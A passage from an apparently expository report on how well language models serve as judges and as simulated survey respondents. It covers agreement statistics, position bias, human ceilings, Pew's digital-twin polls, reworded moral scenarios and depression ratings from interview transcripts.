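That is far too high. The possible labels are A, B and tie, and Norman and colleagues describe them as balanced and put chance agreement at about one third. At that level, a raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77, and a kappa of 0.511 would need a raw agreement of only 0.67.

Ties probably account for much of the discrepancy, because the raw figure leaves out every comparison that the humans called a tie and the kappa apparently doesn't. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, humans prefer the first response 42 times, prefer the second 42 times and call 16 ties. Suppose also that a judge never calls a tie, picks each side 50 times and matches the humans on 71 of the 84 comparisons with a winner. Its raw agreement without ties is 85%. Over all 100 comparisons, its raw agreement is 71%, chance agreement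 is 42% and kappa is 0.50. Raw agreement and kappa therefore differ by 35 points if only kappa includes the ties, by 21 if both include them and by 15 if neither does.

The tie counts in this example are invented, but RewardBench supports the explanation. Every pair in RewardBench has a winner, and the chance agreement implied by the published figures is between 0.50 and 0.60 for all 21 judges, about as expected. JudgeBench fits less well, because the implied figure is close to 0.5 for most judges but 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human ties can't explain the 0.77, since the labels record which answer is correct.

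Raw agreement overstates how well these judges match human raters, but by less than the headline gap suggests. A kappa of 0.4 to 0.5 on MT-Bench is still only moderate agreement.

### A good judge of what?

Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Some of these changes in rank mean little, because all 21 judges have kappas between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, and a tiny difference can move a judge several places. The range on JudgeBench is wider, from 0.271 to 0.875.

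The benchmarks also measure different things. On JudgeBench, which measures how well a model spots correct answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have kappas of 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606. On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, the same three models score 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457, so the large gains on JudgeBench came with almost no gain on MT-Bench. A researcher who wants to know whether office workers would find an email polite therefore can't learn much from a judge's score on mathematics.

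A judge can give repeatable verdicts and still be biased by the order of the responses. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, 0.992, yet chose the response in its favoured position about 69% of the time. Swapping the two responses changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench items and 37% of JudgeBench items. Most judges were less consistent on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts on only about 2% of its items.

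Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found the same problem with scores instead of comparisons. Two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, graded 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times each. They gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of answers, respectively. Their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at 0.275 and 0.340, and were about 23 and 10 points too high. The human raters correlated with each other at 0.967, which is very high for open-ended answers, so noise in the human scores can't explain the models' poor agreement with them.

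### Agreement across different kinds of judgement

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested how much the agreement between models and humans depends on what is being judged. They combined 20 datasets with human labels into a collection called JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to JudgeBench) and ran 11 models on it. The models mostly got the same instructions as the human raters, but were also told to answer with one of the permitted options and not to explain, so they gave the kind of one-word judgements this report is about.

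GPT-4o did best overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 on categories and an average rank correlation of 0.50 on graded scales. The averages conceal enormous variation:

| What GPT-4o judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Generated recipes | rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries | rank correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
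| English–German translations (2020) | rank correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Replies in topical conversations | kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The last column estimates how well a single human rater agrees with the combined human ratings. GPT-4o is at or above that level for recipes and factual consistency but far below it for conversations.

When a model refused or explained itself instead of answering, Bavaresco and colleagues substituted a random permitted answer. This pulls kappa towards zero, so it may explain some of the near-zero scores on medical safety, where models often gave explanations. It can't explain a kappa of −0.24. All six models in the main results had negative kappas on the dataset with that score, so either the models systematically disagreed with the human raters or the question and labels were mismatched in some way.

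Every model's graded ratings correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues tentatively suggest that non-experts rely more on surface features. The models' ratings also agreed better with people's ratings for human-written text than for machine-written text, which is a problem because most people use simulated raters to grade machine-written text.

These models are from 2024, and the 2026 judges in Norman and colleagues' study are much better at judging correctness. But that study used only pairwise comparisons, so it doesn't show whether the weaknesses in conversation and safety ratings remain.

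### Ratings that predict something else

*Can GPT replace human raters?* (Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues, 2025) tests models' ratings of metaphors, such as "Sarcasm is a knife", against something other than ratings. Psycholinguists need to know how familiar or comprehensible such phrases are before using them in experiments, so they usually ask dozens or hundreds of students to rate them. Mangiaterra and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the students' instructions for 687 English and Italian metaphors, limited each answer to one token, and averaged the three most likely ratings, weighted by their probabilities. "Evolution is a lottery" got 2 with probability 0.768, 3 with 0.195 and 1 with 0.037, for a score of 2.158.

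GPT-4o's scores correlated with the human averages at 0.79 for comprehensibility. For familiarity, the correlations were 0.61 in English and 0.65 in Italian, and for how easily a metaphor brings an image to mind, they were 0.37 in English and 0.65 in Italian. The model's familiarity ratings were closer to the human ones for metaphors about mental traits ("Parents are shields", 0.77) than for metaphors about physical traits ("Some singers are nightingales", 0.60).

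The researchers then substituted the model's ratings for the human ratings that earlier experiments had used as predictors. In one experiment, people had to decide quickly whether a phrase made sense. They responded faster to more familiar metaphors, and GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted response times nearly as well as the human ratings did, with each explaining about 30% of the variation.

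The results for brain responses were more mixed. The N400 is a dip in electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a word, and is smaller for familiar metaphors. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted the size of the N400 at electrodes over the centre and back of the head, with an estimated effect of 0.57, compared with 0.95 for human ratings. At the front, only the human ratings predicted it. The model's imageability ratings didn't predict it at either location, although human imageability ratings did when tested on their own.

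I find predicting response times more convincing than another correlation with human ratings, because a model can't do it just by copying the way people use a seven-point scale. The model's familiarity scores, at least, contain information about how people process metaphors. The model could still arrive at those scores differently from people, for example from how often it has seen similar phrases. Memorization can't be entirely ruled out either, though 364 of the 687 metaphors came from datasets that weren't online before the models' training cut-off.

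### The human ceiling

If two people often disagree about whether an email is polite, we shouldn't expect a model to agree with either of them all the time. Researchers therefore compare the model's agreement with people to the agreement among people, which is called the human ceiling. The name is misleading because a model can exceed this level, as GPT-4o did on recipes.

One way to exceed it is to compare the model with an average. Each person's ratings mix something shared with the other raters and something personal, such as a dislike of the phrase "per my last email". Averaging keeps the shared part and cancels some of the personal part. Suppose that any two people's ratings correlate at $r$, and the model's ratings correlate at $q$ with each person's. If the personal parts are independent, the model's correlation with the average of $k$ people is

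$$q_k = q\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}}$$

If a model is exactly as good as one more human rater, with $q = r = 0.3$, its correlation is 0.41 with the average of three people and 0.51 with the average of 16. The second correlation is higher only because the average includes more people.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that an LLM judge correlated much better with the average of 16 experts than pairs of experts did with each other. A seventeenth expert would also correlate much better with that average than with individual experts, so this comparison doesn't show that the judge agrees with experts better than another expert would.

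Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, made a similar comparison on tasks where people barely agreed at all. Three people and GPT-5 rated images, job-application messages and funny acronyms that participants had made with a chatbot. Averaged over the tasks, the correlation was 0.298 between two people and 0.301 between GPT-5 and the average of the three people. The researchers concluded that the judge agreed with humans about as well as humans agreed with each other. The formula above gives a fairer standard, the correlation we would expect between a fourth person and that same average:

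| Task | Two people | GPT-5 and the average of three | Fourth person and the average (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.50 |
| Messages | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.39 |
| Acronyms | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.32 |

By this estimate, GPT-5 was at least as good as another person at comparing an image with its target, and about half as good at judging persuasive messages and jokes. These figures are rough because each task had only 54 submissions, which gives each correlation a standard error of about 0.14, and because the formula is only approximate for rank correlations.

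Comparing the model with one person at a time avoids the problem. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where the task was to judge whether a chatbot's response broke a given rule, kappa was 0.71 between the model judge and individual people and 0.76 between people. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), LLM judges graded 135 submissions for memorization, validity and structure. Across the three scores, kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 between the judges and each of five experts, and from 0.62 to 0.91 between pairs of experts. With a clear rubric, recent judges can agree with people almost as closely as people agree with each other.

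Averaging ratings from several models helps less than averaging ratings from several people if the models make the same mistakes. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in many languages, individual model judges correlated with each other at about 0.83 but with individual people at only about 0.65. Averaging the ratings of such judges leaves little random noise, but it does not remove any errors they share.

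Human raters sometimes agree too little beyond chance to provide a useful benchmark for models. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three annotators check whether models' analyses of human-rights cases contained the required steps of legal reasoning. The annotators agreed 97% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.14 because nearly every step was present. Three frontier models matched the human consensus on 96% to 98% of steps, but a judge that always answered "present" would probably have done about as well. The models' ratings of how thorough each step was had correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 with the consensus, but the annotators' own agreement on thoroughness was also barely above chance. The analyses were too similar for the study to establish whether the models are good or bad judges of legal reasoning.

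Conversely, a set of items that differ a lot will produce a high correlation, because any rater can put "Thank you so much!" above "Are you stupid?" This matters for the best-known result in the field. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's moral judgements correlated at 0.95 with people's average judgements across 464 scenarios. According to Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), the model first saw 16 other scenarios. The result persuaded many people that models could stand in for participants, at least in pilot studies. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2024) that moral psychology still needs human subjects, and *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) later challenged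 the claim with reworded scenarios. Even taken at face value, the correlation measures only how well the model ranked scenarios by their average rating, not how much people disagreed over each one.

### The same order with different standards

Rasch measurement can separate a model's ranking of items from its strictness. *Rating the Raters* used the version called the many-facet model on a collection of social media comments, which people had rated with ten questions about hatefulness. If $p_k$ is the probability that a rater gives answer $k$, with higher answers meaning more hateful, then

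$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is the hatefulness of the comment, $\delta$ is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on the question, $\alpha$ is the rater's severity and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for moving up to answer $k$. Despite the name, a rater with higher severity is less likely to call a comment hateful. If one rater's $\alpha$ is 0.69 lower than another's, the first rater's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers are twice as high for any comment.

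Nine models' ratings put about 6,000 comments in nearly the same order as human ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But all nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median person. They applied the overall label "hate speech" especially readily, but were generally less likely than their overall severity would predict to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. The researchers' reading of examples suggests that the models took the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide more literally.

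Reversing the order of the ten questions also made four of the nine models significantly less likely to rate comments as hateful. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up to a more hateful rating fell by almost half. All nine models had a lower threshold for rating comments about Muslims as hateful than their general severity predicted, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people. A moderation team that set one cut-off for every comment would therefore treat these groups differently, and could not detect this from the 0.916.

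Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, asked whether people and language models find the same items hard to rate. They fitted two many-facet statistical models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries, one for eight human raters and one for 17 open-weight language models of up to 14 billion parameters. For each summary and each quality, such as coherence, they measured how far the ratings differed from the fitted model's predictions. A large average difference means the raters were erratic on that item, even after allowing for their strictness.

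Estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.371 between people and models, but these measures of difficulty correlated at only 0.089. Restricting the comparison to expert humans and the larger judges raised the correlation for quality to 0.688, but the correlation for difficulty was still only 0.092. Models were most erratic when judging whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, whereas people had more trouble judging coherence. Some of the mismatch must come from noise, since an average error over three or eight people is a crude measure. Still, a researcher who plans to send only the hard items to humans shouldn't assume that the models' disagreements will identify those items.

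### Agreeing for the wrong reasons

Agreement is calculated only from the answers, so it can't show why the raters gave them. For example, classifiers given only surface form matched two thirds of the human votes in MT-Bench. Bavaresco and colleagues raise a related worry about their own design, that people and models may agree because they share biases.

People can rate things for odd reasons. In the main experiment by Morabito and colleagues, 162 people worked with a chatbot after reading a description that overstated, matched or understated its abilities. Those who read the overstated description rated the chatbot higher before using it, and using it narrowed the gap but didn't close it. How well people did on the tasks didn't predict how their opinion changed. A simulated rater that matched these people perfectly would have to reproduce the effect of the description.

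To find out what a judge relies on, researchers need items on which good and bad reasons lead to different answers. A small example is the LLMBar data in JUDGE-BENCH, where the judge chooses which of two responses better follows an instruction. In the adversarial half, the worse response is designed to look more appealing. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on ordinary pairs and 0.58 on adversarial ones. Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model, did nearly as well on ordinary pairs, at 0.72, but dropped to 0.20 on adversarial ones.

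## Studies that compare simulated survey respondents with real ones

Researchers can write a persona prompt that describes a real survey respondent, ask the model the same questions, and compare each simulated answer with the person's own. The model usually has to pick from a few fixed options, much as it does when it judges an email.

The practice of simulating survey respondents with language models goes back to *Out of One, Many*, in which Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 thousands of short backstories taken from real participants in US surveys and called the resulting answers "silicon samples". They argued that GPT-3's biases were useful because they varied by demographic group. With the right backstory, the model's answers were distributed much like those of the matching group.

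In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues gave ChatGPT descriptions of real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Study and asked it to answer as each of them, rating how warmly they felt towards various groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the answers varied less than real people's did. Minor changes to the prompt's wording also changed the answers, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months.

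### Wrong average, wrong spread, wrong person

Simulated respondents can be right in one way and wrong in another. Suppose four employees rate the politeness of an email from 1 to 5, and three different models each simulate all four of them:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.12 |
| Model A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.12 |
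| Model B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.12 |

Model A has the wrong average, and model B has too little spread. Model C's answers would give perfect poll results overall, but they have zero correlation with the real answers, so they don't help predict how Ann or Dev answered.

The average squared error splits into the same three parts. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the real answers, $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ for those of the simulated ones, and $r$ for the correlation between them,

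$$\text{error} = (\hat\mu - \mu)^2 + (\hat\sigma - \sigma)^2 + 2\hat\sigma\sigma(1 - r)$$

The errors are 1 for model A, 0.5 for model B and 2.5 for model C. Model B does best because its cautious guesses near the middle are never far off, but a pollster using it would conclude that nobody in the office finds the email very rude. Only the first two terms need to be small for a model to simulate a poll, but all three must be small for it to replace a person.

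### How Pew built its respondents

The most thorough recent test is Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). It used January, March and April 2026 surveys of the American Trends Panel, Pew's nationally representative panel of randomly selected US adults. Pew built a "digital twin" of each respondent, a simulated respondent with that person's characteristics. The main results come from Claude Opus 4.6 on a low reasoning setting.

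Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains that the model received a detailed profile of each real respondent. The profile included age, sex, income, religious attendance, union membership and votes in recent elections, along with 71 answers the person had given to a 2025 survey of political attitudes, on questions such as whether most people can be trusted. GPT-5.1 then wrote an "expert reflection" on each profile, describing what a social scientist might infer from it. Each simulated respondent, or twin, answered one question at a time, with its earlier answers in the prompt. It saw the questions and options in the same order as the real person had, and in Spanish if that person had taken the survey in Spanish.

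The prompt in Pew Research Center's *Appendix A* (2026) is meant to prevent several known problems. It instructs the model to know only what its role would know, to allow for cognitive biases, and to consider that "multiple people with the same profile may nevertheless answer questions differently".

### Errors in the overall figures

Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated twins' results differed from the real respondents' by an average of 12 percentage points. On about 28% of questions, the average difference was over 15 points. Sampling error is too small to explain this. Pew compared 4,981 people with their twins in the April survey, and a simple random sample of that size has a standard error of at most 0.7 points. Weighting increases the standard error, but not to anywhere near 12 points. Pew had used the January survey to choose between set-ups, which could have made the error in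 that survey smaller, but it was 11.3 points in January and 11.2 in April.

Some of the misses involved recent news. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) compares real and simulated approval of President Trump's performance in two of the surveys. Real approval fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while simulated approval stayed at 46%. Reusing the 40% from Pew's autumn 2025 survey would have given errors of 3 and 6 points, compared with the model's 9 and 12.

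Other simulations have estimated Trump approval more accurately. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that one system, THESEUS, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on that question but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or lower-profile ones. Their firm, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the answer. The pattern is still plausible, because a model's training data contains more text about opinions that pollsters measure constantly. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that synthetic data was less accurate than polling averages even for elections, which should also be easier to simulate. Across 14 races, the synthetic data missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points (root mean square error), compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same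 day.

Pew's twins answered factual questions correctly more often than people did, and news doesn't explain the gap. Asked which right the First Amendment guarantees, 52% of people and 98% of twins answered correctly. On the purpose of NATO, the figures were 56% and 99%. Where a survey offered "not sure", people were about four times as likely as the twins to choose it, even though the prompt had explicitly allowed for ignorance. This suggests that such an instruction is a poor substitute for information about how often people don't know the answer.

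### Answers that nobody gives

A twin poll can get the overall balance of opinion right and still misdescribe the public. These are Pew's results on abortion:

| Abortion should be | US adults | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Legal in all cases | 23% | 13% |
| Legal in most cases | 37% | 49% |
| Illegal in most cases | 28% | 37% |
| Illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% |

Among the twins, 62% favour legal abortion, compared with 60% of the people. If the options are numbered from 1 to 4, the means are also close, at 2.24 for the twins and 2.27 for the people. But the twins' answers vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.67 instead of 0.94, and no twin wants abortion illegal in all cases, although 11% of Americans do. The four percentages are off by 10.5 points on average, so the average error across answer options can be large even when the total share in favour is nearly correct.

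In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 47% of the questions had at least one option that no simulated twin chose, whereas people chose every option at least once. The twins' answers about sleep also varied less than people's. Asked how often they had trouble falling asleep, 77% of twins answered "some days", compared with 36% of people. No twin reported sleeping four hours or less, or ten hours or more.

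Telling the model that people with the same profile can differ probably can't fix this. The model answers for one twin at a time, without access to the other twins' answers. If it gives "some days" a probability of 0.95 each time, about 95% of the twins will give that answer. Some of the flattening may also come from the readout, so Ahnert and colleagues' comparison of eight answer methods is relevant here.

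The errors in spread don't always go in the same direction. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) repeats the January survey with GPT-5.1, whose average error was 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Opus 4.6 in the same test. Opus tended to choose middle options such as "somewhat", while GPT tended to choose the ends of the scale. Among people who had voted for Trump in 2024, 65% approved of him very strongly, compared with 46% of their simulated twins with Opus and 88% with GPT. GPT also put the share of Americans dissatisfied with the way things were going at 100%, compared with 70% for Opus and 69% for real respondents. Because the direction of the error depends on the model, a researcher can't correct for it by stretching every simulated distribution by a fixed amount.

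Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, found an even larger gap between simulated and real answers to a Korean questionnaire about digital skills. Respondents rate how well 14 statements about tasks such as sending a file apply to them, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much). The researchers had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answer as 1,300 personas who matched the adult population on age, education, region and sex. After brief reasoning, the model gave one digit per statement. People chose the lowest category in 21.5% of their answers about computers and 13.7% of those about mobile devices, compared with 0.18% and 0.30% for the model.

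Among real respondents aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86.3% gave the lowest answer to every computer item, but no persona did. To test whether the personas lacked relevant details, Song and Hong added information about each person's access to and use of technology. This raised the use of the lowest category only to about 1.3%. For 25 personas whose descriptions said they hadn't used the internet in the past month, the model gave the second-lowest answer to 75% of the computer items and the lowest to 17%. Real people who reported no internet use gave the lowest answer to 78%.

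Cronbach's alpha, a general version of the KR-20 statistic, did not reveal the reduced variation in the simulated answers. On the questions about computers, it was 0.944 for the model and 0.965 for people. Alpha depends on the ratio between the variation on individual items and the variation in total scores, and both had shrunk by similar proportions. A test developer with only the simulated answers would have merged the two lowest categories, since hardly anyone seemed to use one of them. Doing the same to the real data would have left 25.8% of people indistinguishable at the lowest possible computer score.

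### Errors about groups

The twins made larger errors about most groups than about the public as a whole:

| Group | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All adults | 12.4 |
| White | 12.5 |
| Asian | 13.5 |
| Democrats and leaners | 13.6 |
| Hispanic | 13.9 |
| Black | 15.1 |
| Republicans and leaners | 16.1 |

Smaller samples make a group's real figures noisier, which must contribute a little to the error. But the largest error is for Republicans, one of the largest groups in the table.

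The twins also exaggerated the differences between groups, according to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026). In January, 72% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats approved of Trump, a gap of 66 points. The gap among their twins was 81 points. Views that were common among real respondents were often nearly unanimous among the twins. For example, 58% of Republicans had a favourable view of Israel, compared with 95% of their twins.

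Picking the most likely answer for each person could have turned the 58% majority on Israel into a near-unanimous one, but it doesn't explain the World Cup result. Only 43% of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the tournament, compared with 97% of their simulated twins. That looks more like a stereotype than an accurate guess repeated too often, and sampling the answers better wouldn't remove it.

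*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the US and Canada. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

Ratto also found that giving every group the survey's overall average would have been more accurate than the models' answers for each group. This is a serious failure if personas are meant to show how groups differ. But the comparison is demanding, because a researcher needs a real survey to know that average. Some of the models' error could come from getting the overall level wrong, even if the differences they predicted between groups were informative.

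### Errors about individuals

The evidence is worse for digital twins, which are models set up to answer as particular people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, using twins built from each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of their human counterparts, and were only modestly more accurate than the same model's answers without any personal information. *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) also describes a study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the people they modelled.

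The error formula shows what a correlation of 0.20 implies. Suppose the twins have the right average and their standard deviation is $k$ times that of the people. Dividing the error by $\sigma^2$ gives

$$\frac{\text{error}}{\sigma^2} = 1 + k^2 - 2rk$$

Giving everyone the average answer means $k = 0$ and an error of 1. The twins have a smaller error only if $k$ is below $2r$, which here means a spread less than 40% of the real one. If they had the full human spread, their error would be 1.6, and a researcher would do better to ignore the profiles and guess the average. The error is smallest at $k = r$, where the twins' spread is one fifth of the real one.

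Unless the profiles predict people very well, one set of simulated answers can't both predict individuals as accurately as possible and match the spread of answers in a real poll. The best guesses about individuals vary less than real answers do, and giving them a realistic spread makes them less accurate. Some complaints that synthetic samples vary too little therefore describe what good predictions from weak information would look like. This doesn't account for the errors of Pew's twins, which often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

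Errors about individuals can also cancel out. In the Verasight experiments, about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump had simulated twins who approved. If enough approvers have twins who disapprove, the overall approval rate will still be close to the real one. But the errors matter to a researcher who wants to know which kinds of people changed their minds.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) has the best result for simulating individuals. Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave the model the transcripts. On the General Social Survey, the simulated people matched the real ones 85% as well as the real ones matched their own answers two weeks later. Models given only demographic facts reached 71% on the same measure. The interviews helped, but a model can reach much of this agreement without them when many questions have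 a popular answer.

### Repeating the same mistake

Bisbee and colleagues worried about answers that drift from one run to the next, but this drift seems easier to fix than wrong answers. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues (2026) repeated a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with three human samples and 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a summary on a research network's blog, gives the main results for 123 survey variables.

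When the researchers had a model write a batch of respondents from one prompt, the results passed the test of consistency between waves 59% of the time. Generating respondents one after another raised the pass rate to 75%. Creating a diverse set of personas, then expanding it into a larger sample, raised the rate to 86%, almost the same as the 87% for human samples. But average alignment with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly every condition.

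This is again reliability without validity. A company could pay for better persona generation, see its simulated results become more stable from week to week, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that they were becoming more accurate. Three weeks is also too short to rule out the drift that Bisbee and colleagues saw over three months.

### Changing one word in a moral scenario

Surveys that ask familiar questions can't easily distinguish a model that responds to a situation from one that repeats what people usually say about similar sentences. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* separates the two with small changes in wording. The researchers took 30 of the moral scenarios behind Dillion and colleagues' 0.95 correlation and changed a word or two so that the meaning changed a lot while the text hardly did. They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or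 the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and put both versions to four models. These are three of the scenarios, with ratings from people and from the mini version of GPT-4:

| Person X... | People | GPT-4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| cut off an elder's beard to *shame* him → to *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| campaigned to release *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
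| *took a shortcut* → *ran* on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |

Across all 30 scenarios, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4 mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B. The ratings from CENTAUR, a version of the Llama model trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, moved by 1.25, so training on human behaviour made little difference here.

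The models' ratings of the original scenarios correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. But all 30 originals describe obviously good or bad deeds and, judging from the published averages, a rater that gave every good deed a 4 and every bad deed a −4 would also have reached 0.99. On the reworded scenarios, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64, with GPT-4 mini at 0.53. People's ratings of the original scenarios correlated with their ratings of the reworded ones at 0.54, so GPT-4 mini did about as well as someone who hadn't noticed the rewording.

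A more charitable explanation is that a model might treat "shave" as a slip for "shame" and rate the sentence the writer seems to have meant. The instructions did warn that strange wordings were not errors, but the warning may have had little effect on the models' ratings. The test is also deliberately harsh, since the researchers looked for edits that made the meaning conflict with the familiar phrasing. The models are old, and newer ones may well distinguish shaving an elder from shaming one. Rerunning 30 scenarios to check would be easy.

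### The case for simulation

Defenders of simulation can reply that most of these studies test the wrong thing. Social scientists often don't need to know what share of people hold a view. They want to know whether one message changes the view more than another, and for that they compare two groups. If the model overstates support by the same amount $b$ in both groups, the error cancels:

$$(\mu_1 + b) - (\mu_0 + b) = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

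*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence for this. GPT-4 simulated participants in 70 preregistered survey experiments, which had measured 476 effects in nationally representative US samples. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which couldn't have been in the training data, so the result is hard to attribute to memorization. GPT-4 is also much weaker than the models Pew used.

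The errors cancel only if they are the same in both groups. Each pair of moral scenarios is a small experiment, with the changed word as the treatment, and there the errors didn't cancel. Swapping "shame" for "shave" raised people's rating by 3.42 points and GPT-4 mini's by 0.08. The two results are compatible if typical survey experiments use messages with effects like those of many messages the model has read about, whereas the rewordings were chosen to break such resemblances. Correlation also ignores scale, so a correlation across hundreds of effects doesn't guarantee that any one of them has the right size.

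On this evidence, simulation is more useful for choosing which of ten familiar-looking messages to test on real people than for predicting the effects of something new. Harding and colleagues object that researchers would need human data to check the simulation anyway, and could then just use that data. This objection is persuasive for a single small study, but less so when a few hundred human answers can check, or statistically calibrate, many thousands of simulated ones.

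## Experiments that change the request and keep the item the same

Researchers can learn what a rating depends on besides the item by keeping the item fixed and changing the request. If a model calls an email polite when A stands for "very polite" and rude when D does, the email can't explain the difference. This design needs no human ratings, so it is cheap and avoids arguments about whose judgement is correct. Without them, though, it can show that two versions of a request produce different ratings but not which rating to trust, so some studies add an outside standard.

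### 880 raters for the same interviews

Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, built 880 simulated raters and applied all of them to 189 interviews with adults. Before the interview, each participant had filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores how often eight symptoms of depression bothered them over the past two weeks, each from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). A total of 10 or more out of 24 counts as a positive screen, and 57 participants (30%) screened positive.

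The models read the transcripts and answered the same questionnaire about each participant. Lin combined 11 open-weight models with five prompt wordings, two versions of the transcript and eight scoring methods, and treated each combination as a rater. The wordings included the questionnaire's own instruction, a prompt telling the model to act as an experienced psychiatrist, and a request to answer as the participant would. One version of the transcript contained only the participant's words, and the other contained the whole conversation. To get a score, Lin either added up ratings of the eight symptoms (given as digits, letters or letters in reverse order) or asked for the total directly. In each case, Lin used either the most likely answer or the expected value.

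Lin forced every rating with a prefix such as "Answer:" and took the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, so random draws can't explain the differences between raters.

No participant got the same decision from all 880 raters. Half of the raters flagged one person whose own PHQ-8 total was only 5. Many raters performed poorly, but 540 had an AUC of at least 0.70, and a random pair of these disagreed on 40% of participants on average. If a share $\pi$ of raters flags someone, the chance that two random raters disagree about that person is roughly $2\pi(1-\pi)$. This is never much above 50%, so 40% is not far from the 50% that coin flips would produce.

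Disagreement fell to 12% among the 75 raters that also found at least 70% of positive screens and cleared at least 70% of the other participants. But a researcher can pick those 75 only after seeing the participants' own answers. Lin also chose 44 raters with sensible settings, without looking at their accuracy, and they disagreed about 31% of participants.

### Dividing up the variance

To find out where such differences come from, researchers split the variance of the scores among its sources. Suppose two models rate three emails:

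| | Email 1 | Email 2 | Email 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Model B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

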